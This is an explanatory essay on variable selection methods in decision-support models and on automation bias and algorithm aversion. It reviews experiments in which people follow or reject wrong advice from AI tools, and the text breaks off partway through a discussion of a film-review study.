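# Human control over machine-selected variables in decision-support systems, and automation bias

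## How a machine selects variables and where a person can intervene

A decision-support system is software that advises a person who makes the final decision. Clinicians use such systems to diagnose patients, and businesses use them to forecast demand. The advice often comes from a model, which is a formula that a computer fits to past cases and applies to new ones. Variables are the measured attributes of a case that a model can use, such as age or blood pressure; machine-learning papers usually call them "features". Variable selection means choosing which of these the model uses or a person sees. In many systems a computer makes that choice, and a person may accept it, or change it and have the computer select again.

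In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) used a dataset of 70,000 patients to build a model that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, for an experiment on how people use advice. They limited the model to six of twelve candidate variables and ran several selection algorithms to help decide which six. The model uses age, weight, body mass index, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and cholesterol. It drops gender, height, glucose, alcoholism, smoking and physical activity, and the last two omissions may well surprise a doctor.

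### Filter, wrapper and embedded selection

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, sort the methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods, which differ in how much the selection depends on the model.

A filter scores the variables before anyone trains a model. A common score is the correlation between a variable X and the outcome Y, R = cov(X, Y) / √(var(X) · var(Y)), where cov is the covariance and var the variance. The filter squares R so that a strong negative correlation counts as much as a strong positive one, then ranks the twelve variables and keeps the top six. Filters remain popular when there are thousands of variables because they need only one calculation per variable and a sort.

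A simple filter of this kind scores each variable separately, so it may rank both weight and body mass index high although they carry much the same information. Worse, it can discard variables that are useful only as a pair. For example, if a disease strikes everyone who has exactly one of two traits and nobody else, and all four combinations are equally common, each trait has zero correlation with the disease, yet the two together predict it perfectly. Keeping overlapping variables can still help, because averaging two independent noisy measurements of the same thing reduces the noise by a factor of √2, as Guyon and Elisseeff point out.

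A wrapper trains the model on different sets of variables and compares how well each version predicts. With twelve variables, a computer could try all 924 sets of six. With hundreds of variables there are too many sets to try, so wrappers take shortcuts. Forward selection trains twelve one-variable models and keeps the best variable. It then tries each of the other eleven alongside it, and continues this way until it has six variables, after training 57 models in total. Backward elimination starts with all twelve and drops the least useful variable at each step. Neither method revisits an earlier step, and Guyon and Elisseeff construct a three-variable example in which the best single variable is not in the best pair. Forward selection takes that variable first and so never finds the pair. Backward elimination finds the pair by dropping that variable, so it can't return the best single variable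 if it continues down to one.

Embedded methods select variables during training. For example, a decision tree that never splits on smoking does not use smoking. These methods do not require retraining from scratch for every candidate set of variables, or holding back part of the training data to compare the sets. Researchers have also begun to use language models to select variables. *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (2024) covers both data-driven and text-based prompts for this task.

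### The lasso

The best-known embedded method is the lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed for linear models. It chooses the coefficients β that make the following quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the outcome for patient i (say 1 for disease and 0 for none), xᵢⱼ is that patient's value on variable j, βⱼ is the weight the model gives that variable, and β₀ is a constant. The first part is the sum of squared errors, and the second is the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by λ, a number of zero or more that someone has to set. For a yes/no outcome, a developer would normally replace the squared error with a measure suited to probabilities, but the penalty works the same way. The developer must first put the variables on a common scale, because otherwise measuring height in metres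 instead of centimetres would change its penalty.

With λ at zero, practically every variable gets a nonzero coefficient, since almost anything reduces the error on past cases a little. When λ is above zero, moving a coefficient away from zero adds a penalty of λ per unit, and this rate is the same for the first small step as for any later one. The first step also reduces the squared error, by an amount that depends on how closely the variable tracks whatever the other variables have left unexplained. If the added penalty is larger than that reduction, the coefficient stays at exactly zero and the variable is out of the model. Variable j stays out when 2|Σᵢ xᵢⱼrᵢ| is below λ, where rᵢ is the fitted model's error on patient i. A larger λ raises the penalty for all twelve variables at once, and in general fewer of them stay in the model.

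Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the squares of the coefficients. It keeps every variable because the square of a very small coefficient adds almost nothing to the penalty. Ryan Tibshirani shows in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression* that, for uncorrelated variables, the lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coefficient, stopping at zero, while ridge divides each coefficient by a fixed number. If the lasso subtracts 0.2, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.3 and 0, so the second variable is dropped. If ridge halves them, they become 0.25 and 0.05, and both variables stay in the model.

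Robert Tibshirani tested the lasso on data from men about to have prostate surgery, using eight variables to predict the level of a blood marker. He set the penalty by generalised cross-validation, which estimates how well each setting would predict new cases. The lasso kept three variables: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had reached the seminal vesicles. He then refitted it to 200 resampled versions of the data. The middle 90 per cent of the coefficients for prostate weight included zero, so the evidence for including that variable was fairly weak.

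### Selected variables and causes

These procedures select variables that help predict heart disease, without testing whether they cause it. Suppose the records held a thirteenth variable, whether the patient takes tablets for high blood pressure. A selection algorithm might keep this variable because it could predict heart disease well, since doctors prescribe the tablets to people at risk. But taking the tablets away would not make anyone safer. Guyon and Elisseeff call it "a leap of faith" to go from correlations in observational data to a claim about what caused what.

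The omission of a variable is just as easy to misread. In the example, height adds no information to a model that already has weight and body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. The omission of smoking is harder to explain. The model may capture its effect through a proxy, meaning another variable that carries much of the same information, or patients may have reported their smoking inaccurately, or the data may contain few smokers. None of this would make smoking harmless. A doctor who wants to lower a patient's risk, rather than estimate it, may care more about smoking than about age, which nobody can change.

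Which variables a machine selects depends partly on chance. Guyon and Elisseeff warn that when variables overlap, adding or removing a few training cases can produce a different subset that predicts equally well. One remedy is to repeat the selection on many resamples of the data and count how often each variable is selected. A reviewer would learn more from reading that smoking was selected in 45 of 100 runs (an invented figure) than from seeing only that it was left out of the final subset.

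### Variables in the model and variables on the screen

The variables a model uses can differ from the ones a person sees. Kornowicz and Thommes showed participants all twelve facts about each patient and highlighted the six that the model used. A participant could therefore notice that a patient smoked and know that the advice was not directly based on that fact. They accepted that the extra information might make people less willing to follow the advice, but argued that real decision-makers often have more detail than the model.

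A screen might instead show only the six variables in the model, or a prediction with no variables at all, in which case a doctor could not tell whether smoking had entered the calculation. "The system selected six variables" is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether the variables were selected for the calculation, the display or both. Removing smoking from the screen hides it from the doctor without changing the model, but removing it from the model changes the advice, though the doctor may still see it on the screen.

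### Control over variables, method and output

A person can control a model's variables, its method or its output. Control over variables is the power to accept, reject, replace or constrain the variables the model uses, for example by requiring it to include smoking. Control over the method is the power to choose the algorithm that learns from those variables, such as a decision tree instead of a linear formula. Control over the output is the power to adjust or overrule the model's prediction without changing the model, for example by raising a patient's estimated risk from 20 to 30 per cent.

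Research papers do not always separate control over variables from other kinds of control. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, group the choice of input factors with the choice of training algorithm as "process control", which they contrast with "outcome control", though they tested the two choices separately. Much of the earlier work concerned control over outputs. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in a paper with the same main title, let people modify an algorithm's forecast and varied how large a change they could make. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews work on control over the forecasting method and reports that people do not always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. This does not show that the same people could pick good variables.

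Interventions also differ in how many patients they affect. Overruling a prediction affects one patient, while changing the variables means retraining the model, and the new version applies to every later patient, including those for whom the old one worked better. In practice, the types of intervention overlap, because raising λ changes a setting of the method and also removes variables.

Kornowicz and Thommes gave half of their participants a weaker form of control than any of these. These participants could choose whether an algorithm, an expert or both together had selected the six variables, but they could not change the variables. The six were the same whatever they chose, so that the advice would not differ between groups. The experiment therefore gives direct evidence about the source of a selection but only indirect evidence about editing one.

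### One round of selection

In each round, the computer selects variables, a person reviews them, and the computer selects again. The computer first presents its six variables, ideally with the model's error and some indication of how stable the selection is. A cardiologist then checks the list against what she knows and sees that weight and body mass index overlap and that smoking is missing.

She then accepts or rejects each variable. Suppose she rejects weight and accepts the other five. "Accept" can mean that a variable may stay or that it must stay, so she has to specify which in the software. She also sets constraints on the next selection, which must include smoking and use at most six variables. The computer selects again under these conditions and retrains the model.

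Height was useless while the model had both weight and body mass index. Now that she has removed weight, height may be selected, because weight can be calculated from height and body mass index. It may also replace diastolic pressure, which she had accepted but not made compulsory. If height is selected, the model will still have the information that weight provided, even though she removed that variable.

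Then she must decide whether to stop. She might stop because the list makes medical sense, because the error no longer falls, or because she has run out of time, and these may not happen at the same point. She should compare versions on development data, the cases set apart for that purpose during construction, and leave a separate set, the test data, untouched until she has settled on a final model. Guyon and Elisseeff insist on that separation even when selection is fully automatic and no person looks at the results between runs.

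### Trust, reliance and the judge-advisor design

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance, in the definition Kornowicz and Thommes adopt, is "a user's behavior that follows from the advice of the system". A doctor may follow a tool she distrusts because she is in a hurry, or ignore one she praises. Her reliance is appropriate when she follows good advice and rejects bad advice. A high rate of following advice may therefore reflect either sound judgement or automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without adequate checking.

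Experimenters often measure reliance with the judge-advisor design. The participant (the judge) studies a case and decides, then sees the advice and decides again. The first decision lets experimenters distinguish influence from agreement, since a participant who had already answered "disease" before seeing the same answer from the machine did not rely on the machine to reach it.

Kornowicz and Thommes ran this design online with 216 people in Britain, none recruited as professionals. Each participant judged 20 heart cases and 20 football matches, rated their confidence in every first decision, and earned £0.20 for each correct answer. Participants received advice only when the model disagreed with them, and the researchers counted a change of mind as a "switch to advice". During the task, nobody learned how accurate the model was or whether their answers were right.

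In the heart cases, participants switched to the model's answer in 53.93 per cent of disagreements. The model was right in 52.98 per cent of those disagreements, and the participants' first answers were right in the other 47.02 per cent. After the second decision, participants were right 49.96 per cent of the time. Switching at random at the same rate would have made them right about 50.2 per cent of the time, so participants often relied on the model but showed no sign of being able to tell its good advice from its bad advice.

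The design is artificial because many real tools show their advice before the doctor commits to an answer, and a person who has just given an answer may defend it. It also measures only reliance on a final answer. To measure reliance on a choice of variables, an experimenter would have to ask people to name their own six variables, show them the machine's six, and then let them choose again.

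## Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion without adequately checking it, even when other available evidence contradicts it. A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion has not necessarily shown this bias, because she may have had good reason to expect the tool to be right and no practical way to tell that it was wrong this time.

Suppose a tool diagnoses heart disease correctly in 90 per cent of patients, a doctor does so in 75 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The tool is right and the doctor is wrong for 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5 per cent of patients, and the reverse is true for 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5 per cent. When they disagree, the tool is therefore right three times out of four. If the doctor knows nothing else that would help her choose, she will be right most often if she always follows the tool. She will still give up a correct diagnosis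 in a quarter of the disagreements, and would seem careless to anyone who looked only at those cases.

Whether she should check the suggestion first depends on what checking costs. As a rough rule, it pays when

c < p × d × L

where c is the cost of the check, p the probability that the suggestion is wrong, d the chance that the check reveals the mistake, and L the harm the mistake would do. If p is 0.1 and d is 0.8, a five-minute check pays whenever a wrong diagnosis would do more harm than the loss of 5 / 0.08 = 62.5 minutes of her time, as a missed case of heart disease plainly would. If the contrary evidence is already on her screen, the check costs almost nothing and she has little excuse for skipping it. Many experimenters try to create that situation. They plant wrong advice, give participants enough information to detect it, and count how often people follow it anyway.

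### Commission and omission errors

Much of the early research comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues began to study what happens when a computer takes over part of a pilot's monitoring. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students performed a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Some also had a computer that watched the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was usually, but not always, right.

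When a gauge showed a problem but the computer gave no alert, students with the computer missed the problem more often than students who had to watch the gauges themselves. Missing something because the machine did not point it out is an omission error. Students also took actions that the computer recommended but the gauges contradicted. Acting on a wrong suggestion from the machine is a commission error.

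Professional pilots made such errors too. In another simulator experiment of the period, pilots received a false alert to shut down an engine, and all of them shut it down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine on such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. This gap between their answers and their actions is a good reason to measure reliance by observing behavior.

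A person can be prone to one type of error and not the other. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt covers two aviation studies in which commission errors were more common, and another with an omission rate of 55 per cent and no commission errors. An experimenter can test for commission errors simply by giving participants bad advice. Omission errors are harder to test for, because something has to go wrong without the machine producing an alert, and participants need a way to respond without a prompt. Most of the recent experiments below measure only commission errors.

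### How the denominator changes the rate

Imagine that a doctor and a tool disagree about 200 patients. The tool is right about 160 of them and wrong about 40, and she decides as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Doctor accepts advice | Doctor rejects advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Wrong advice | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

She followed wrong advice 20 times. That is 10 per cent of the 200 cases, 17 per cent of the advice she accepted, and 50 per cent of the wrong advice she received. The 50 per cent figure measures how likely she is to follow the tool when it is wrong. The 10 per cent figure also depends on how often the tool is wrong, so it would fall if the developers improved the tool, even if she became no more careful.

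The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. She rejected correct advice in 30 per cent of all cases and accepted wrong advice in 10 per cent, so she seems three times as prone to the first error as to the second. But she rejected only 37.5 per cent of the correct advice and accepted 50 per cent of the wrong advice.

Researchers can also compare how often people accept right and wrong advice. If the two rates are equal, people are not telling good advice from bad. The rates were nearly equal in Kornowicz and Thommes's heart experiment, at about 54 per cent each.

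In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each participant judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy, using a guide to wing and tail shapes. In most trials, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The recommendations were wrong half the time by design. The main counts cover AI advice on the five easier pictures, where participants could check the answer against the guide.

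Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated with their model that the rates were about twice as high, at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

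The difference between the groups is fairly convincing, but its cause is less clear. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may have helped. But the public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets answered in 2025. The cadets also scored higher in practice, with 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent, and more of them were men. The model adjusted for practice scores, sex and knowledge of AI, but it could not separate the effect of West Point's training from the effects of the three-year gap or the kind of person who chooses a military career.

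### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement. It can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

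In their experiment, aversion seemed far more common than automation bias. The researchers counted aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. However, only about half of the trials had correct advice to reject, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. More likely, the count includes people who were already right. The number of trials is close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice, whether or not the advice differed from the participant's first answer, and the researchers treated advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. A cadet who identified a plane correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept her answer would then count as averse.

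Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a person who keeps her first answer may simply be confident in it. For these reasons, the experiment only weakly supports the claim that aversion is more common than automation bias. The figures for bias are more reliable, because a person who switches from a right answer to a wrong one has clearly followed the advice.

Some researchers call a person algorithm-averse if she rejects advice from an algorithm that she would accept from a human. Neither the cadets nor the public were averse by that standard. Cadets changed their answer in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent of trials with advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent.

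There is better evidence that professionals can rely on a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as statistically independent of their own information, which was a mistake because the same scan may well mislead both the radiologist and the AI in the same way. The example of the doctor and the tool at the start of this section assumed independence to keep the arithmetic simple. If the doctor and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, her agreement with the tool should reassure her less.

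The same person can therefore show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The doctor in the table followed half of the wrong advice and rejected over a third of the right advice. Telling her to trust the tool less would lead her to follow less wrong advice but reject more right advice. Dietvorst and colleagues have tried to reduce aversion by letting people adjust forecasts, but the adjustments can also make the forecasts worse.

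### Wrong advice from a machine and from a person

People also follow bad advice from colleagues, so to isolate the machine's influence, an experiment needs to present the same advice as coming from a machine for some participants and from a person for others. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and gave the mark he or she thought it deserved. The 5 was always wrong. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for the rest, and they could work it out from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers attributed the 5 to a colleague for about half of the teachers and to an AI grader for the others.

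When the fair mark was 8, so that the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they believed an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the average distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent in the raw averages.

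When the fair mark was 2, so that the 5 was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, which was not a significant difference. The label may still have affected lenient marks, because the confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Stronger evidence for the asymmetry comes from Goulas and colleagues' analysis of all the teachers together, in which the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

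The AI label explains only a small part of the teachers' mistakes. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would be off by three points, so an average gap of 1.38 means that teachers kept nearly half of the error even when it came from a colleague. The AI label increased that gap by about a fifth. Every teacher saw a mark before giving one, so the experiment can't show how well they would have graded without seeing one.

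### Wrong advice compared with no advice

That comparison requires some participants to work alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that the language model in their experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

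In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The live model had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The additional answers were mostly wrong. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without the model answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2 per cent, so some people with the model must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with the model were also much more confident. With no money at stake, they averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

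Marcoccia and colleagues expected money to make people more cautious. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. Under this rule it pays to answer only if you are more than 50 per cent sure. In the first experiment to remind participants of the rule at every question, those without the model declined 41 per cent of the questions and got 27 per cent right, while those with the model declined 8 per cent and got 16 per cent right. On these figures, an average participant lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the model and about 36 cents with it. The risk of losing money did reduce how often people consulted the model, from an average of 5.27 of the six questions to 4.53. In the last experiment the advice appeared without anyone asking for it,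 and people declined 7 per cent of the time with money at stake, against 39 per cent without the model.

Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, the results cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail. Other current models that the team tried were often right about most of the same questions, so someone who had found chatbots reliable had a reason to follow this one. The experiments show clearly that wrong advice did harm and that people almost stopped saying "I don't know", but not how much of this was automation bias in the strict sense. The researchers also did not test whether people say this as rarely when the AI is usually right.

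### Doctors and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group had access to the original recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, with little difference between the groups.

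Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points in each. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, measures automation bias by the difference in scores. But part of this difference could arise without bias, because the doctors with flawed recommendations also received three fewer correct ones. No group worked without AI, so we cannot tell whether the errors made doctors perform worse than they would have alone.

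*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Experience seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. It is unusual for a tool to be wrong in 30 per cent of cases after a perfect start,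 so these figures should not be used to predict results in an ordinary clinic.

Other researchers found doctors more resistant. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment in which wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21 per cent, while doctors' accuracy held steady. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but we cannot tell from similar notes whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

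### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed that people follow machines too readily because they want to save effort, regard the machine as an authority, are busy with other tasks, or feel less responsible for a shared decision.

The most consistent evidence is that people defer to save effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. In the film experiments, people with access to the model gave more correct answers when money was at stake, so some had followed it although they could do better. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Checking is less worthwhile when mistakes are rare (a small p in the rule above), so saving effort is sometimes sensible. A prompt that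 tells people where to look may therefore help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors who saw a reliability rating beside each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who did not.

The idea that machines have special authority has more mixed support. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers to rate the grader's ability and estimated that these ratings accounted for 73 per cent of the AI label's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers gave their ratings after grading the exercise, and may have been justifying the marks they had just given. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders for both harsh and lenient marks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent. Among the West Point cadets, whether the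 adviser had been extensively tested mattered more than whether it was an AI. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials after advice from a well-tested source and in 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in testing.

The clearest evidence on workload dates from 1993, when Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people overlooked failures of an automated monitor when they had other tasks at the same time, especially if the monitor's reliability had been constant. The newer experiments add little. The aircraft task had time limits of seven or ten seconds, but no group did it without a limit for comparison.

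Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people also made fewer commission errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy. This fits the idea that sharing a task with a machine dilutes responsibility, but people may also work harder when they expect to answer for mistakes. Adding a second person does not necessarily help, since crews of two in flight simulators were no better than single pilots at noticing problems the automation had missed.

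### Errors about variables

All of these experiments concern advice about a final answer or judgement, so applying their concepts to the choice of variables is an inference, though a fairly natural one. A user would make a commission error by accepting a spurious variable, which predicts the outcome in past data only by chance or because of a quirk in data collection. A user who failed to notice that the machine had left out an important variable would make an omission error.

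Suppose most of the heart patients in the records came from one specialist clinic, and the computer proposes "clinic" as a variable. The variable predicts well in these records but may be useless at another hospital. A cardiologist who knows where the records came from and still accepts the variable makes a commission error. If she reads a list of six plausible variables and never asks about smoking, which is not on it, she may be making an omission error. Like the students whose computer gave no alert, she gets no warning, because the list doesn't show what is missing.

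The health technology news site Digital Health Insights reported research by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues in which an AI classified patients by their sensitivity to a treatment. Doctors relied on this classification when judging whether the treatment worked, even when the evidence contradicted it. In one experiment, patients recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment, but the doctors still did not notice that it was useless. The classification was in effect a spurious variable. The evidence is only indirect, though, because the doctors were judging a treatment, not deciding whether a model should include that variable.

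Accepting the machine's choice of variables can also be justified. A computer comparison across 70,000 patients is far better evidence than a cardiologist's judgment on whether weight or body mass index is the better predictor. But the cardiologist is better placed to know that a clinic treats unusual patients, or that nurses record a test result only after the diagnosis. She also has more reason to check a variable than a single diagnosis, because a bad variable can affect every later patient.

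These errors would be harder to measure than mistakes in identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile, because two different sets of variables may predict equally well, and a reviewer who accepts either has made no error. An experimenter could avoid this problem by including a variable that is pure noise and withholding one that is known to matter. She could then report separately the proportion of reviewers who accepted the noise variable and the proportion who failed to ask for the missing one.

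Algorithm aversion is even harder to identify, because whether rejecting a variable is a mistake depends on what the model is for. A cardiologist who rejects the variable for blood-pressure tablets loses a useful predictor if she wants to estimate a patient's risk, but she may well be right to reject it if she wants to know how to lower that risk.

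## How people judge a variable the machine proposes

A cardiologist who rejects a variable the machine proposes may be keeping a serious error out of the model or discarding useful information, depending largely on why she rejects it.

### Grounds for rejecting a variable

One reason to reject a proposed variable is that it will be unavailable when a doctor needs the prediction. If a laboratory takes two days to report an enzyme level, nobody can enter it on the evening a patient arrives. The model then has to run with the value missing or estimated, and it will probably do worse than its developers expected.

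Other variables leak the outcome, meaning their values depend on what the model is supposed to predict. For example, hospital records might show who attended cardiac rehabilitation. Nearly all of these people would have heart disease, because doctors refer patients there after the diagnosis. A model with this variable would look very accurate on past cases but be no help with patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

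A variable can also reflect past treatment. Patients with some warning sign may have done well because doctors who saw the sign treated them promptly. The model's low estimate of their risk would then become wrong if doctors used it as a reason to stop giving that care.

Unavailable variables, leaks and traces of past treatment can all make predictions worse in use, but testing rarely reveals them because the test data usually come from the same records as the training data and have the same faults. Removing such a variable will therefore often lower the model's measured accuracy even when it improves predictions for new patients.

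People can object to a variable as unfair without believing that it predicts badly. Someone may think a lender should not use an applicant's postcode, for example, even if it predicts default quite well. Removing it may then make the predictions worse, both on past cases and once the system is in use.

When a variable looks implausible, there is good reason to investigate, because the oddity may come from data leakage, past treatment or a mistake in the data. But implausibility is only weak evidence that the model will predict badly, since true patterns can be surprising, and a variable that overlaps with others can get an odd coefficient in a model that predicts well.

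### Asthma in the pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of past treatment distorting a variable. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of their programs produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

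In the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recounts how the researchers took this rule to the project's doctors, who decided it was probably a true pattern in the data. The doctors regard asthma as a serious risk in pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients immediately, and often put them straight into intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The care was so effective that asthmatic patients died less often than other patients.

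Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, 20 per cent would die at home, and 11 per cent of other patients die. A model fitted to the records estimates an asthmatic patient's risk at 5 per cent, which is correct if she goes to intensive care. But if the hospital uses that estimate to decide whether to admit her, and sends her home because her risk is lower than other patients', it rises to 20 per cent.

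The doctors knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia, but the data did not include this. The dataset Caruana and colleagues analysed in 2015 has 46 variables for each patient, from age to chest X-ray findings, and none records intensive care. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have helped, because those patients had received the same treatment.

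Nobody has confirmed the doctors' explanation by experiment. Caruana points out that it would be unethical to collect the data needed to test it, which would presumably mean withholding care from people with asthma. The explanation is still much more believable than the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and ignoring it could lead to a patient's death.

If the researchers reject the variable by setting the weight for asthma to zero, the model may still underestimate an asthmatic patient's risk, because it treats her like an otherwise similar patient without asthma. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts could instead change the model so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The experts would have to use medical judgement to set the size of the increase, because the records do not show it. If the researchers retrained the model without asthma, a proxy such as wheezing could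 bring back part of the same pattern.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but nobody could read it as they could read the rules. On one dataset it scored 0.86 on AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Logistic regression, a simpler method with one visible weight per variable, scored 0.77. The researchers chose logistic regression because, although they could have repaired the network's estimates for asthma, they couldn't know what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially good care and therefore appeared to be at low risk.

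Caruana and colleagues analyzed 14,199 patients in 2015 using a newer kind of model that graphs the effect of each variable. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower it too, and the researchers suspected the same cause. They wanted to investigate further before removing either variable.

The graph for heart rate looked strange for a different reason. The model barely distinguished between rates from 40 to 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in this range. For 91 per cent of patients the record gave a heart rate of zero, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. A reviewer who rejected heart rate would have lost a useful variable, since patients with very low or very high rates were at high risk.

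### Prior knowledge against a displayed score

The doctors in the pneumonia project had time to discuss one strange rule. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested how people judge many variables in quick succession. In their "decision study", 100 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk helped a computer classify film reviews as positive or negative. The variables were 56 words, and participants marked each one as relevant or irrelevant to the task. The study provides direct evidence of how people accept and reject variables, which most research on automation bias does not.

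For each word, participants saw ten short extracts from reviews and two scores, one for a model that included the word and one for a model that left it out. The scores were supposed to be F1 scores, a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into two groups:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

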